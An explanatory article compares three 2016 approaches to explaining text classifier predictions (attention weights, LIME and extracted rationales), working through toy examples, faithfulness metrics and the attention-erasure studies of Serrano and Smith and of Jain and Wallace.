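# Explaining text classifiers with attention, local surrogate models and extracted rationales: Yang et al., Ribeiro et al. and Lei et al. (2016) compared

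## What it means to explain a text classifier's prediction

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories. Classifiers are used to filter spam, sort questions by topic and identify whether a review is positive or negative. Many are neural networks, which compute their output using hundreds of thousands of learned numbers or more, and nobody can tell from looking at those numbers why the network classified a given review as negative. Researchers have therefore developed methods for explaining predictions. In work on text, an explanation usually marks or scores the input words and is meant to show why the classifier gave its output for one particular text.

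Three papers from 2016 offer different ways to explain a text classifier's prediction. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, built a classifier that puts a weight on every word and sentence, and they took the weights as a sign of which ones had contributed to the decision. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a simple model to the behaviour of any classifier around a single text. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained a two-part classifier in which one part selects a short passage and the other must make the prediction from that passage alone.

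*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) cites the three papers together, along with a 2018 paper, as work on explaining text classification. The grouping makes sense because all three methods explain an output by identifying words in the input, but they are otherwise not very similar. Lei and colleagues wrote at the time that their work differed from LIME in what counts as an explanation and in how to derive one.

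### From words to a prediction

A neural network works on numbers, so it first replaces each word with a word vector, a list of numbers learned so that words with similar meanings have similar lists. The vector for "good" is the same wherever the word occurs, which is a problem for a classifier of reviews. Yang and colleagues point out that "good" can appear in a review with the lowest rating, either because the customer liked one part of the service or because "not" comes before it.

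A context encoder deals with this by turning each word vector into a hidden state that depends on the surrounding words as well as the word itself. The encoder in the 2016 attention model processes the sentence once in each direction, then joins the two results at each position. In "service not good", the hidden state for "good" can therefore contain information about "not".

The network must still combine the hidden states into a single vector for the whole text, and attention is one way to do this. The network computes a nonnegative attention weight for each hidden state, and the weights sum to 1. It then multiplies each hidden state by its weight and adds the results to get a weighted average. If the weights for "service", "not" and "good" are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the hidden state for "good" counts twice as much as the one for "not". A final layer turns the average into a probability for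 each category.

The attention weight of 0.6 on "good" multiplies a hidden state that may include information from "not", so the weight doesn't show that "good" was twice as important as "not".

Only Yang and colleagues' method uses attention in this usual sense. Lei and colleagues call their selection of words "a type of stochastic attention", but note that the architecture and training objective differ. Their model either selects or rejects each word instead of giving it a fractional weight, and the part that makes the prediction receives only the selected words. LIME does not use attention. It only needs to run texts through the classifier and record the outputs.

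### What makes an explanation a good one

Attention weights and selected passages are built-in explanations because the model produces them while making its prediction. LIME is post hoc because it computes an explanation after training, for a model not designed to give one. The survey *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses LIME as its typical example of a post hoc method and notes that such methods generally do not affect the classifier's performance.

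Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against assuming that a built-in explanation is safer because there is no second model that might get the first one wrong. They argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking like any other, and give attention as a case where researchers accepted the claim first and began to doubt it later. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that give evidence for their predictions, are more trusting of models that select a passage. They regard these models as faithful by construction because we know exactly which words the predicting part received. Attention weights don't tell us this, but even when we know which words were selected, we don't know why the selecting part picked them.

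All three methods explain one prediction at a time, which is the usual approach. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) covers 50 papers, of which 46 give such local explanations and only four describe how a model works across all inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues connect the two kinds of explanation with two decisions a user may face, whether to act on a single prediction and whether to deploy a model. An explanation that is accurate for one text may be a poor guide to the next, because a word that matters in general may not matter in a particular text, and vice versa.

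The most important distinction is between faithfulness and plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can easily be one without being the other. If a classifier ignores "not" and labels "service not good" as positive, an explanation that marks only "good" is faithful, but most people will find it unconvincing. Serrano and Smith observe that an explanation can be faithful even when the prediction is wrong.

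The opposite case, in which an explanation looks reasonable but has nothing to do with how the model reached its prediction, is the dangerous one. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees such an explanation alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They argue that human judgement cannot detect the problem, because a person who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it. Showing that people make better decisions with explanations does not establish that the explanations are accurate either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though every highlight would misrepresent how the model made its prediction.

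They also think it is a mistake to ask for perfect faithfulness. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information and will be inaccurate for some inputs. They want a way to say how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks or texts.

### The review "service not good"

For example, a toy classifier could assign a review a 0.9 probability of being positive if it contains "good" without "not", 0.1 if it contains both words, and 0.5 if "good" is absent. For the full review "service not good", the probability of positive is 0.1, so the classifier predicts negative with a probability of 0.9. The word "service" has no effect.

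This shows how local and general accounts can differ. In most reviews "good" suggests a happy customer, but in this one its presence lowers the probability of positive from 0.5 to 0.1.

Now suppose that someone offers a rationale, a subset of the words, as the evidence for the prediction. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two scores for it. Both use the probability of the class that the classifier predicted for the full text, and both stay with that class even if the shortened text would get a different one:

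- sufficiency score = probability on the full text − probability on the rationale alone
- comprehensiveness score = probability on the full text − probability on the text without the rationale

A low sufficiency score is good, since it means that the rationale alone nearly reproduces the prediction. A high comprehensiveness score is good, since it means that the classifier loses confidence when the rationale is gone. Either score can be negative, if the shortened text makes the classifier more confident than the full one did. For the toy review, where the predicted class is negative, the scores are:

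| Rationale | Probability of negative, rationale alone | Sufficiency score (lower is better) | Probability of negative, rationale removed | Comprehensiveness score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {not} | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| {good} | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| {not, good} | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| {service} | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |

The best rationale by sufficiency is {not, good}, which reproduces the prediction exactly. The best by comprehensiveness is {not}. Removing "not" leaves "service good", which the classifier labels positive. Removing both words leaves only "service", which it scores as neither positive nor negative, so removing more of the evidence changes the prediction less.

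Neither score is wrong here. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, point out that calling a word "important" can mean either that the prediction would change if the word changed or that the prediction would stay the same as long as the word stayed. They call the first necessity, which other researchers often call comprehensiveness, and the second sufficiency. Their example is a perfect hate speech detector given the sentence "I hate women". The word "women" should be highly necessary, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but not sufficient, because merely mentioning women is not hate speech either. The word "not" in the toy review is in a similar position.

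Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree about which rationale is better even when the rationales are the same length and negation plays no part. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show this by comparing two-feature rationales for a four-feature input, using a model whose output never falls when a feature is added. With the output scaled to a probability, one rationale scores 0.65 on sufficiency and 0.75 on comprehensiveness, and another scores 0.70 and 0.95. The first is better by sufficiency, where lower is better, and the second by comprehensiveness, where higher is better. They conclude that what a rationale is supposed to assert cannot be determined from the rationale alone, and that the score has to be chosen according to how the rationale will be used. The same split occurs outside constructed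 examples. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), a study of explanations across languages, describes explanations routed through English that contain enough evidence to support the label, although the model could have reached that label from other words.

Attention weights and LIME give every word a number, so a subset of words must be chosen before either score applies. DeYoung and colleagues take the words with the highest numbers, as many as human annotators marked on average in the same dataset. To avoid depending on a single cut-off, they also average each score over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words.

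### Where the two scores mislead

Neither score is enough on its own. In the table, {service} gets the same sufficiency score as {not}, although removing {service} has no effect on the prediction and removing {not} reverses it. Marking the entire review would give 0 and 0.4, the same scores as {not, good}, so neither score penalises the inclusion of unnecessary words.

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, found worse cases in real data. They reverse the sufficiency score, so that 1 is the best value, and cut off negative results. One of their classifiers detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments and predicts "no attack" even for an empty text. An empty rationale for the harmless comment "makes sense. have a good one" gets 0.971 for sufficiency and 0 for comprehensiveness. Another comment contains two insults, but the human annotators marked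 only one. The marked insult gets 1.0 for sufficiency but 0.001 for comprehensiveness, because the other insult is enough for the classifier to predict an attack. So a rationale that any reader would accept can fail one of the tests, and a score means little unless we know what the classifier predicts for an empty text.

Deleting words also creates a problem. Removing "good" from the review leaves "service not", which no customer would write. The toy rule still determines the output for this text, but a trained network has probably seen nothing like it. As Balkır and colleagues note, a change in the network's output might come from the strangeness of the text and not from the missing word. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) adds softer versions of both scores for this reason. These blank out random parts of each word vector instead of deleting whole words, and the share blanked out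 depends on the word's importance rating in the explanation.

Balkır and colleagues replace words instead of removing them, using a language model to fill the gaps with likely phrases. When they tried the language model BERT, it kept producing the same few common words. Earlier research had also found that BERT predicts a hidden word correctly about half the time. If the replacement is the original word, the classifier's prediction does not change, so a predictable word looks unimportant however much the classifier relied on it. They switched to a model that writes phrases of varying length, and trained it only on texts labelled as neutral so that the filler would not be hateful.

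## Yang et al.: attention over words and sentences, and what erasing it shows

Yang and colleagues built their classifier for texts of several sentences, such as restaurant reviews. They called it a hierarchical attention network because it uses attention first to combine the words of each sentence into a sentence vector, then to combine the sentence vectors into a document vector. They displayed the weights from both steps for a few documents and found that sensible words received high weights, but they never checked whether the predictions depended on those words. In 2019, Serrano and Smith tested for such dependence by setting attention weights to zero in trained networks of the same design and recording how often the predicted category changed.

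### How the network combines words and sentences

Each word enters the network as a word vector of 200 numbers. The context encoder is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which moves through the sentence one word at a time and keeps a running state of 50 numbers. At each word, the GRU computes a candidate state from the word vector and the previous state. It then blends the candidate with the previous state:

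new state = (1 − z) × previous state + z × candidate state

Here z is the update gate, which the GRU computes from the current word and the previous state. It has a value between 0 and 1 for each number in the state. Where z is 0.2, four fifths of the new value comes from the previous state. A second gate, the reset gate, controls how much the previous state contributes to the candidate. In "service not good", the state at "good" may therefore consist largely of what the GRU carried over from "service not".

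Another GRU runs through the sentence backwards, and the network joins the two states at each word into a hidden state of 100 numbers. The hidden state for "service" can therefore contain information about "good".

The network then computes an attention weight for each hidden state h:

- u = tanh(Wh + b), where W is a learned matrix, b is a learned vector, and tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1
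- score = u · c, where c is a learned context vector
- weight = exp(score) ÷ the sum of exp(score) over all words in the sentence

Finally, the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the sentence vector is the average of the hidden states using those weights. The context vector c starts random and changes during training, but a trained network uses the same c for every text and category. Yang and colleagues compare it to a fixed question, "what is the informative word".

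Suppose the scores for "service", "not" and "good" are 0, 1 and 2. Their exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Each extra point of score multiplies a word's weight by about 2.7 relative to the other words. A word's weight also depends on the other words' scores. A fourth word with a score of 2 would lower the weight of "good" to 0.40, although the score of "good" would not change.

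The network then repeats the procedure for sentences. A new bidirectional GRU runs over the sentence vectors and produces a hidden state for each sentence, which can contain information about neighbouring sentences. A new attention layer, with its own context vector, takes a weighted average of these hidden states to form the document vector. The final layer multiplies the document vector by a learned matrix, adds a learned vector and applies softmax to get a probability for each category. If the whole review is "service not good", there is only one sentence, so its weight must be 1.

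Training adjusts all of these learned numbers together to raise the probability of the correct category. The training objective does not include explanation, so it does not reward the network for giving high weights to the words that a person would pick, or even to the words that influence its output most.

### Accuracy with and without attention

Yang and colleagues tested the network on six datasets. Five contain reviews, and the network predicts the reviewer's rating. The sixth, Yahoo Answers, contains questions with their answers, and the network assigns each to one of ten topics. To find out how much attention contributes, they also trained a version called HN-AVE, which takes a plain average, giving every word in a sentence and every sentence in a document the same weight.

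| Dataset | Categories | Best earlier model (%) | Plain average, HN-AVE (%) | Attention (%) | Gain over plain average (points) | Gain over best earlier model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp 2013 | 5 | 65.1 | 67.0 | 68.2 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| Yelp 2014 | 5 | 67.1 | 69.3 | 70.5 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Yelp 2015 | 5 | 67.6 | 69.9 | 71.0 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| IMDB | 10 | 45.3 | 47.8 | 49.4 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| Yahoo Answers | 10 | 71.2 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 0.6 | 4.6 |
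| Amazon | 5 | 59.6 | 62.9 | 63.6 | 0.7 | 4.0 |

The gains in the table are differences between the published accuracies. For Amazon, the paper's text gives a gain of 6.0 points over the best earlier model, but that is the gain over a word-based network that scored 57.6 per cent. A character-based network had already scored 59.6 per cent.

Attention improved accuracy on every dataset, by 0.6 to 1.6 points. On Yelp 2013, the 1.2-point gain corresponds to about 400 of the roughly 33,500 test reviews. But HN-AVE also beat every earlier model, and it accounts for more than half of the total improvement on each dataset. So most of the network's advantage came from its encoders and two-level structure rather than from attention.

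The accuracy figures therefore give only limited support for treating attention as an explanation. The weights carry some useful information, since the network predicts better with them. But a network that weights all words equally does nearly as well, perhaps because the hidden states already contain most of what the final layer needs. Other researchers used uniform weights again in 2019 to test whether attention matters to a model's predictions.

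### The case for treating the weights as an explanation

In their introduction, Yang and colleagues write that attention "provides insight into which words and sentences contribute to the classification decision". They support this claim with the weights of two words across many reviews and with pictures of a few documents. In their conclusion, they more modestly describe the visualisation as a "convenient side-effect".

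Yang et al. examine the attention weights of "good" and "bad" in the Yelp 2013 test reviews. The weight of "good" ranges from almost 0 to almost 1, so the network does not assign the word a fixed importance. When they split the reviews by rating, the weights of "good" are mostly low in one-star reviews and increase with the rating, while the weights of "bad" do the opposite. They conclude that "good" matters more in reviews with higher ratings.

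The pattern is evidence that the weights respond to context, but it doesn't show how much "good" influences the predicted rating, because nobody removed the word from the five-star reviews to see whether the rating fell. The weights also depend on sentence length, because they sum to 1 within each sentence. Other things being equal, a word gets a higher weight in a short sentence. If happy customers tend to write "Good food!" and unhappy ones use "good" in long sentences of complaint, the weights will differ by rating even if the network scores the word in the same way. Yang et al. do not separate the effect of sentence length from that of context.

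Yang and colleagues show the weights as heat maps. They colour each sentence by its sentence weight and each word by its word weight multiplied by the square root of the sentence weight. The square root keeps important words in unimportant sentences visible. For example, if two words each have a word weight of 0.5 and their sentences have weights of 0.64 and 0.04, multiplying the weights directly would give 0.32 and 0.02, a ratio of 16 to 1. With the square root, the results are 0.4 and 0.1, a ratio of 4 to 1. This makes the heat maps easier to read, but the word colours understate how unequally the network weighted the two sentences.

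The paper prints heat maps for four documents, two from Yelp and two from Yahoo Answers, all of which the network classified correctly. The highlighted words suit their categories and include "delicious" and "amazing" in a positive review, "terrible" in a negative one, and "zebra", "stripes", "camouflage" and "predator" in a question that belongs under science and mathematics. But the heat maps can only establish plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg warn against inferring that the network used words because they suit the category.

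Information from a sentence with a low attention weight can still reach the document vector through the hidden states of neighbouring sentences, because the sentence-level GRU runs over the whole review before the network computes the weights. In one Yelp review, the customer writes that they don't even like scallops, but that these ones were amazing. According to Yang and colleagues, the network uses the context to identify the review as positive and ignores the remark about not liking scallops. The remark's low weight is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

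A high attention weight also doesn't show that a hidden state favours the category the network chose. The context vector is the same for all categories, so the weight shows only how much the hidden state counts in the average. In *Enhancing Hyperspace Analogue to Language (HAL) Representations via Attention-Based Pooling* (2026), for example, the classifier correctly labels as negative a sentence that calls a film's cinematography brilliant and its acting completely awful. The highest weight, 0.296, is on "brilliant", ahead of "awful" with 0.266 and "completely" with 0.235. The paper treats this single sentence as confirmation that the model takes both sides of the review into account. A user who took the top word as the reason for the prediction would wrongly conclude that "brilliant" made the classifier label the sentence negative.

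*Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes* (2026) describes a system that screens such notes for suspected HIV and deals with this by adding a separate masking step. The system first estimates the size of each word's effect by multiplying the word's attention by the weight of the passage that contains it and adding up the results over all occurrences. It then masks the word everywhere in the patient's notes and determines the sign of the effect from which way the prediction moves.

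Models based directly on the 2016 network still use attention as the explanation. Tan and Kok (2025), in *Explainable AI for Comprehensive Risk Assessment for Financial Reports*, adapt the network to rate companies' risk from their annual reports. They argue that attention gives more accurate explanations than LIME because the weights come directly from the model, without approximation. This argument assumes that a number the model uses must also measure importance. As further evidence, they remove the most attended words and sentences and measure the effect on the model's performance.

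### Erasing a single attention weight

Serrano and Smith treat attention weights as a ranking of how much each item mattered to the output. They test this ranking by erasing items. The trained network processes a document as usual up to its final attention layer. They then set one or more of that layer's attention weights to zero, scale up the rest so that they sum to 1 again, and run the network's final layer on the new weighted average.

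In "service not good", the attention weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Erasing "good" leaves 0.09 and 0.24, and dividing both by their sum gives 0.27 for "service" and 0.73 for "not". Without this renormalisation, the weighted average would shrink towards zero, and the output might change only because the network was not trained on such small vectors.

Erasing the attention weight on "good" is different from deleting the word, because the context encoder has already processed the full sentence and the hidden states for "service" and "not" may still contain information about it. Serrano and Smith chose to erase weights because they wanted to test whether the weights rank the importance of the hidden states that the attention layer receives, whatever those states contain. They regard this as the lowest standard that attention could be expected to meet, because it ignores everything that happens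 between the words and the attention layer.

They trained networks on Yahoo Answers, IMDB, Amazon and Yelp data. Their hierarchical networks follow Yang et al.'s design, and their tests cover only the final attention layer, which in these networks weighs sentences. To test attention over words as well, they trained flat networks with a single attention layer over all the words in a document. Their networks were less accurate than the original on Amazon, at 56.9 per cent against 63.6. They suspect this was because they spent too little time training the word vectors and because memory limits forced them to use smaller batches. They found the same patterns in the networks that matched or came close to the original accuracies.

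For each document, they erased the item with the highest weight and compared the effect with that of erasing another item chosen at random. They measured the effect in part by the change in the probabilities of all the categories. The top item nearly always had the larger effect, and in the exceptions the two weights were usually close together. This result favors attention, but the size of the gap between two weights was a poor guide to the gap between their effects. Even when the top weight exceeded the randomly chosen item's by 0.4, the two erasures often changed the probabilities by almost the same amount.

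They also counted decision flips, the cases in which the predicted category changed. These are the results for the hierarchical networks with a GRU encoder, as percentages of test documents:

| Dataset | Only erasing the top sentence flips the decision | Only erasing the random sentence does | Both do | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
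| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

Erasing the sentence with the highest attention weight flips the network's decision much more often than erasing a random one. On IMDB, the decision flips in 14.4 per cent of documents, compared with 3.6 per cent for the random sentence. But in 84 to 90 per cent of documents, neither erasure changes the decision. The network would therefore usually have made the same prediction without the sentence that someone might cite as the reason for it.

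Repetition may explain part of this. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to identify the topic. The sentence with the most attention may then be, in Balkır and colleagues' terms, sufficient for the prediction but not necessary, and erasure tests only necessity. Serrano and Smith offer this explanation but still find the result surprising, because the hierarchical networks typically have ten or fewer sentences to weight.

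Another of their results supports the idea that the evidence is spread out. They repeated the test, this time ranking sentences by attention weight multiplied by its gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in that weight. Erasing the top sentence in this ranking flipped the decision more often than erasing the sentence with the highest attention weight, but only in 11 to 18 per cent of documents in the same networks. So the sentence with the most attention is often not the most influential, but in most documents the top sentence in the better ranking isn't decisive either.

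### How many weights must go before the decision changes

If no single item decides the outcome, the top few might do so together. Serrano and Smith therefore erase items one after another, starting from the top of the ranking, until the decision changes. A good ranking should change it after few erasures. They compare the attention ranking with a random ranking, a ranking by gradient, and a ranking by attention times gradient. The ideal comparison would be with the smallest set of items that could change the decision, but finding that set means trying every combination. A document of 16 sentences has more than 65,000 combinations, and the number doubles with each further sentence.

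A made-up example shows how the gradient can do better. The final layer of the network is linear, so its score for a category is the weighted average of a separate score for each hidden state. Suppose that a two-category network predicts "negative" when the average is above zero and "positive" when it is below:

| Word | Attention weight | Hidden state's score for "negative" | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
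| service | 0.09 | −0.2 | −0.02 |
| not | 0.24 | 2.0 | 0.48 |
| good | 0.67 | −0.4 | −0.27 |

The contributions add up to 0.19, so the network predicts "negative". The attention ranking starts with "good", whose hidden state has most of the weight in the average. Erasing it raises the average to 1.41, which makes the network more confident in the same prediction. The average falls to −0.2 and the decision flips only after "not" is erased as well. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the hidden state's score, so the gradient ranking starts with "not", the word that the decision depends on. Erasing "not" alone lowers the average to −0.38 and flips the decision.

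The trained networks often behaved in this way. Serrano and Smith tested 16 networks with context encoders, covering four datasets and four designs. Erasing by attention often flipped the decision faster than erasing at random. But in 10 of the 16 networks, erasing by gradient flipped the decision with a smaller set than erasing by attention in more than half of the test texts. In all 16, erasing by gradient needed the smaller set in at least 1.6 times as many texts as erasing by attention did. Multiplying the gradient by the attention weight often helped slightly, but the gradient alone came close.

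Attention is better at picking a single item than at picking a set. In 14 of the 24 networks Serrano and Smith tested, which included some without a context encoder, erasing the top item by attention flipped the decision more often than erasing the top item by gradient. The gradient ranking's advantage comes from texts where several items must be erased to flip the decision. Ranking by the product of attention and gradient did better than attention even on single items in all 24 networks. *Reading Why* (2026) reports a similar result for a transformer, a newer type of network that uses attention throughout. When the test deletes whole words, attention times gradient is the best ranking apart from trying every deletion.

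The comparison can only provide evidence against attention. If another ranking flips the decision with fewer erasures, the attention ranking did not put the most important items first. Even if none of the other rankings does, a smaller set of items that would flip the decision may still exist. Serrano and Smith do not present gradients as the correct answer. They draw a conclusion only about attention, which they describe as a noisy predictor of importance that "should not be treated as justification for a decision".

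Many decisions also flipped very late, whichever ranking set the order of erasure, especially in the flat networks with a GRU encoder, where a text may have hundreds of words. Softmax usually gives a few words large weights and the rest tiny ones. In many texts, the decision flipped only after all the words with large weights and many of those with tiny weights had been erased, although a heat map of the weights suggests that a handful of words explain the prediction. Even a perfect ranking would be of limited use here, because a list of several hundred necessary words explains little.

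A small experiment on ignoring low-weight words and sentences is consistent with this. In *Pruning and Sparsemax Methods for Hierarchical Attention Networks*, Ribeiro, Felisberto and Neto (2020) trained a version of the 2016 network that ignores every word and sentence with a weight below 0.05 (João Ribeiro is not the Ribeiro who introduced LIME). On two-category IMDB reviews, it averaged 87.01 per cent accuracy over three training runs, while the ordinary network averaged 87.08 over five. A network can evidently learn to classify reviews without the low-weight words and sentences. This doesn't contradict the finding that an ordinary network relies on them, because the pruned network could adapt during training. The result suggests that reviews contain enough repeated evidence for a network to reach the same accuracy from different parts of the text.

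### Why networks without a context encoder behave better

Serrano and Smith suspected that the encoder caused many of the late flips. A GRU that runs over the whole text can copy information from a few informative words into the hidden states of many others, where it remains after the informative words' own hidden states are erased.

They tested this by varying how much context the encoder uses. Some of their networks have a convolutional encoder, which computes each hidden state from the word and at most two neighbours on either side. Others have no context encoder and apply attention directly to the word vectors. In the flat networks, decisions flipped much earlier with the convolutional encoder than with the GRU, and earlier still with no encoder. The pattern was weaker in the hierarchical networks, perhaps because two sentences on either side already make up much of a short review.

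Ranking by attention also improved without an encoder. It was generally at least as good as ranking by gradient, although ranking by the product of attention and gradient still often needed fewer erasures. In a flat network of this kind, the item with an attention weight of 0.67 represents only the word "good", so erasing it removes everything that the word contributed.

The single-erasure results are harder to interpret. The table gives the percentage of documents in which each erasure flipped the decision of a hierarchical network, along with the network's accuracy:

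| Dataset | Top sentence, GRU | Random sentence, GRU | Top sentence, no encoder | Random sentence, no encoder | Accuracy, GRU | Accuracy, no encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 9.2 | 1.8 | 20.7 | 6.2 | 74.6 | 73.1 |
| IMDB | 14.4 | 3.6 | 41.4 | 9.9 | 50.3 | 46.1 |
| Amazon | 10.3 | 5.4 | 39.6 | 19.8 | 56.9 | 51.2 |
| Yelp | 10.4 | 3.4 | 26.4 | 13.6 | 63.0 | 58.6 |

Without an encoder, erasing the sentence with the most attention flips the decision two to four times as often, but erasing a random sentence also flips it more often, by a similar factor. Serrano and Smith attribute this to more brittle decisions, meaning that almost any change can switch the network to another category. So the higher flip rates alone do not show that attention has become a better guide. The comparison with the gradient ranking is stronger evidence, because all the rankings in it are tested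 on the same network.

*Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect attention to be informative in this simple case. It analyses a two-category classifier with one attention layer directly over the word vectors. It scores each word by subtracting its count in negative texts from its count in positive texts, then dividing by the total number of words in the data. It shows that training leads the attention layer to select the words more strongly associated with one of the labels.

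Removing the encoder makes the weights easier to read but lowers accuracy by 1.5 to 5.7 points in the table. A flat network without an encoder also cannot represent "not good" as a unit. It can only average the separate contributions of "not" and "good", so if "not" pushes the prediction towards negative in "not good", it must do so in "not bad" as well. The weights are easiest to trace back to words in the networks that use context least, although Yang and colleagues wanted attention to capture context.

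Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, identified a more specific problem with recurrent encoders, which is that the hidden states within a text tend to be similar to one another. They used an LSTM, a close relative of the GRU, and measured the average cosine similarity between each hidden state and the mean of all the hidden states in the text. This is 1 if they all point in the same direction. Across their datasets it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77, well above the values for vectors with random directions. If the hidden states for "service", "not" and "good" are nearly identical, then the weights 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 give nearly the same average as 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the weights have little effect on the output and cannot explain it.

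The same paper casts doubt on the plausibility of attention weights, which the four heat maps from 2016 had seemed to support. In the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, punctuation marks received 28.6 per cent of the attention but made up only 11.0 per cent of the text. On Amazon reviews the figures were 34.0 and 10.5 per cent. Mohankumar and colleagues think that the hidden state at a comma or full stop may summarise the surrounding text. If so, it is reasonable for the network to attend to it, but a reader learns nothing from a highlighted comma.

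They then added a penalty for similar hidden states to the training objective. On Yelp, the similarity fell from 0.53 to 0.06, while accuracy fell only from 95.6 to 95.4 per cent. Punctuation now received 3.1 per cent of the attention. When they repeated Serrano and Smith's procedure of erasing the highest weights first, decisions flipped much sooner than in the ordinary LSTM. Annotators compared the two models' weights on 200 Yelp reviews and preferred the new model's in 72.3 per cent of cases. This is good evidence that similar hidden states are part of the problem, since reducing the similarity made the weights more informative. The penalty can therefore be used to build a classifier with more informative attention, but it does not help anyone interpret the attention weights of a network already trained without it.

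### Limits of the erasure tests

Serrano and Smith erased only sentence weights in the hierarchical networks, so their results do not directly test the highlighted words in the 2016 heat maps. The nearest evidence comes from the flat networks with a GRU encoder, where erasing the largest word weight flipped the decision in 8 to 15 per cent of texts and erasing a random one did so in about 1 per cent or less. The top word therefore matters more than a random word, but it isn't decisive in most texts.

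A decision flip is also a strict test. If erasing a sentence lowers the probability of the predicted category from 0.95 to 0.55, the sentence was influential, but with two categories the decision stays the same. Serrano and Smith add that high weights might identify the hidden states that contribute most towards any category, not just the predicted one. The weight on "brilliant" in the negative film review could be right in this sense, but their ranking tests would count it as a failure. They did not see a good way to test this looser claim.

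Serrano and Smith chose text classification because a change in the model's prediction is meaningful when there are only five or ten categories. In translation or text generation, where the output can be any word in the vocabulary, almost any change to the weights might alter the output. They also examined only one form of attention, in the final attention layer. Transformers compute several sets of weights in each of many layers, and Serrano and Smith say that these might behave differently. They reject attention weights as a ranking of importance but leave open whether the weights could be interpretable in some other way.

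## The dispute over whether attention weights are explanations

Two papers disagreed about whether attention weights can explain a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reported that attention usually fails two requirements that they thought a faithful explanation should meet. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that one of the requirements was too strict and that Jain and Wallace had tested it incorrectly. They tried to show that the earlier paper had not ruled out attention as an explanation, not that attention does explain predictions.

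According to Jain and Wallace, if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested this mainly on networks with a bidirectional LSTM as the context encoder and one attention layer over the words. For comparison, they also trained an averaging model, which has an attention layer too but computes each word's hidden state from that word alone.

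### Agreement with other importance measures

They compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. Leave-one-out importance is the change in the output when the word is deleted and the network runs again. The second measure is the gradient of the output with respect to the word's input. They held the attention weights fixed when computing gradients because they wanted to know how much a word matters given the attention that a heat map shows for it.

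They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which takes every pair of words in a text and asks whether both measures put the pair in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In "service not good", the attention weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so "good" ranks first, then "not", then "service". Under the toy classifier from the beginning, deleting "not" changes the probability by 0.8, deleting "good" changes it by 0.4 and deleting "service" has no effect. Two of the three pairs of words are in the same order in both rankings, while "not" and "good" are reversed, so τ is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33.

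These are Jain and Wallace's averages for six classification datasets. The two figures in a cell are for the two categories:

| Dataset | Task | Attention and gradient, LSTM | Attention and gradient, averaging model | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | positive or negative film review | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.30, 0.31 |
| SST | positive or negative sentence | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.34, 0.33 |
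| 20 Newsgroups | baseball or hockey | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.05, 0.14 |
| AG News | world or business news | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.77, 0.75 | 0.35, 0.32 |
| Diabetes | hospital notes, diabetes or not | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.44, 0.38 |
| Anemia | hospital notes, acute or chronic | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.42, 0.44 |

Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.37 means that attention and gradients rank about 69 per cent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The figure is about 83 per cent for the averaging model on IMDB, but only 54 to 57 per cent for the LSTM on 20 Newsgroups.

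The averaging model's good result follows partly from its design, because when the attention weights are held fixed and each hidden state depends on one word, a word's gradient is its attention weight multiplied by another factor. But the averaging model also does better on leave-one-out, by about 0.375 on average, and its design doesn't guarantee that result. Jain and Wallace therefore blame the context encoder, as Serrano and Smith did for the late decision flips.

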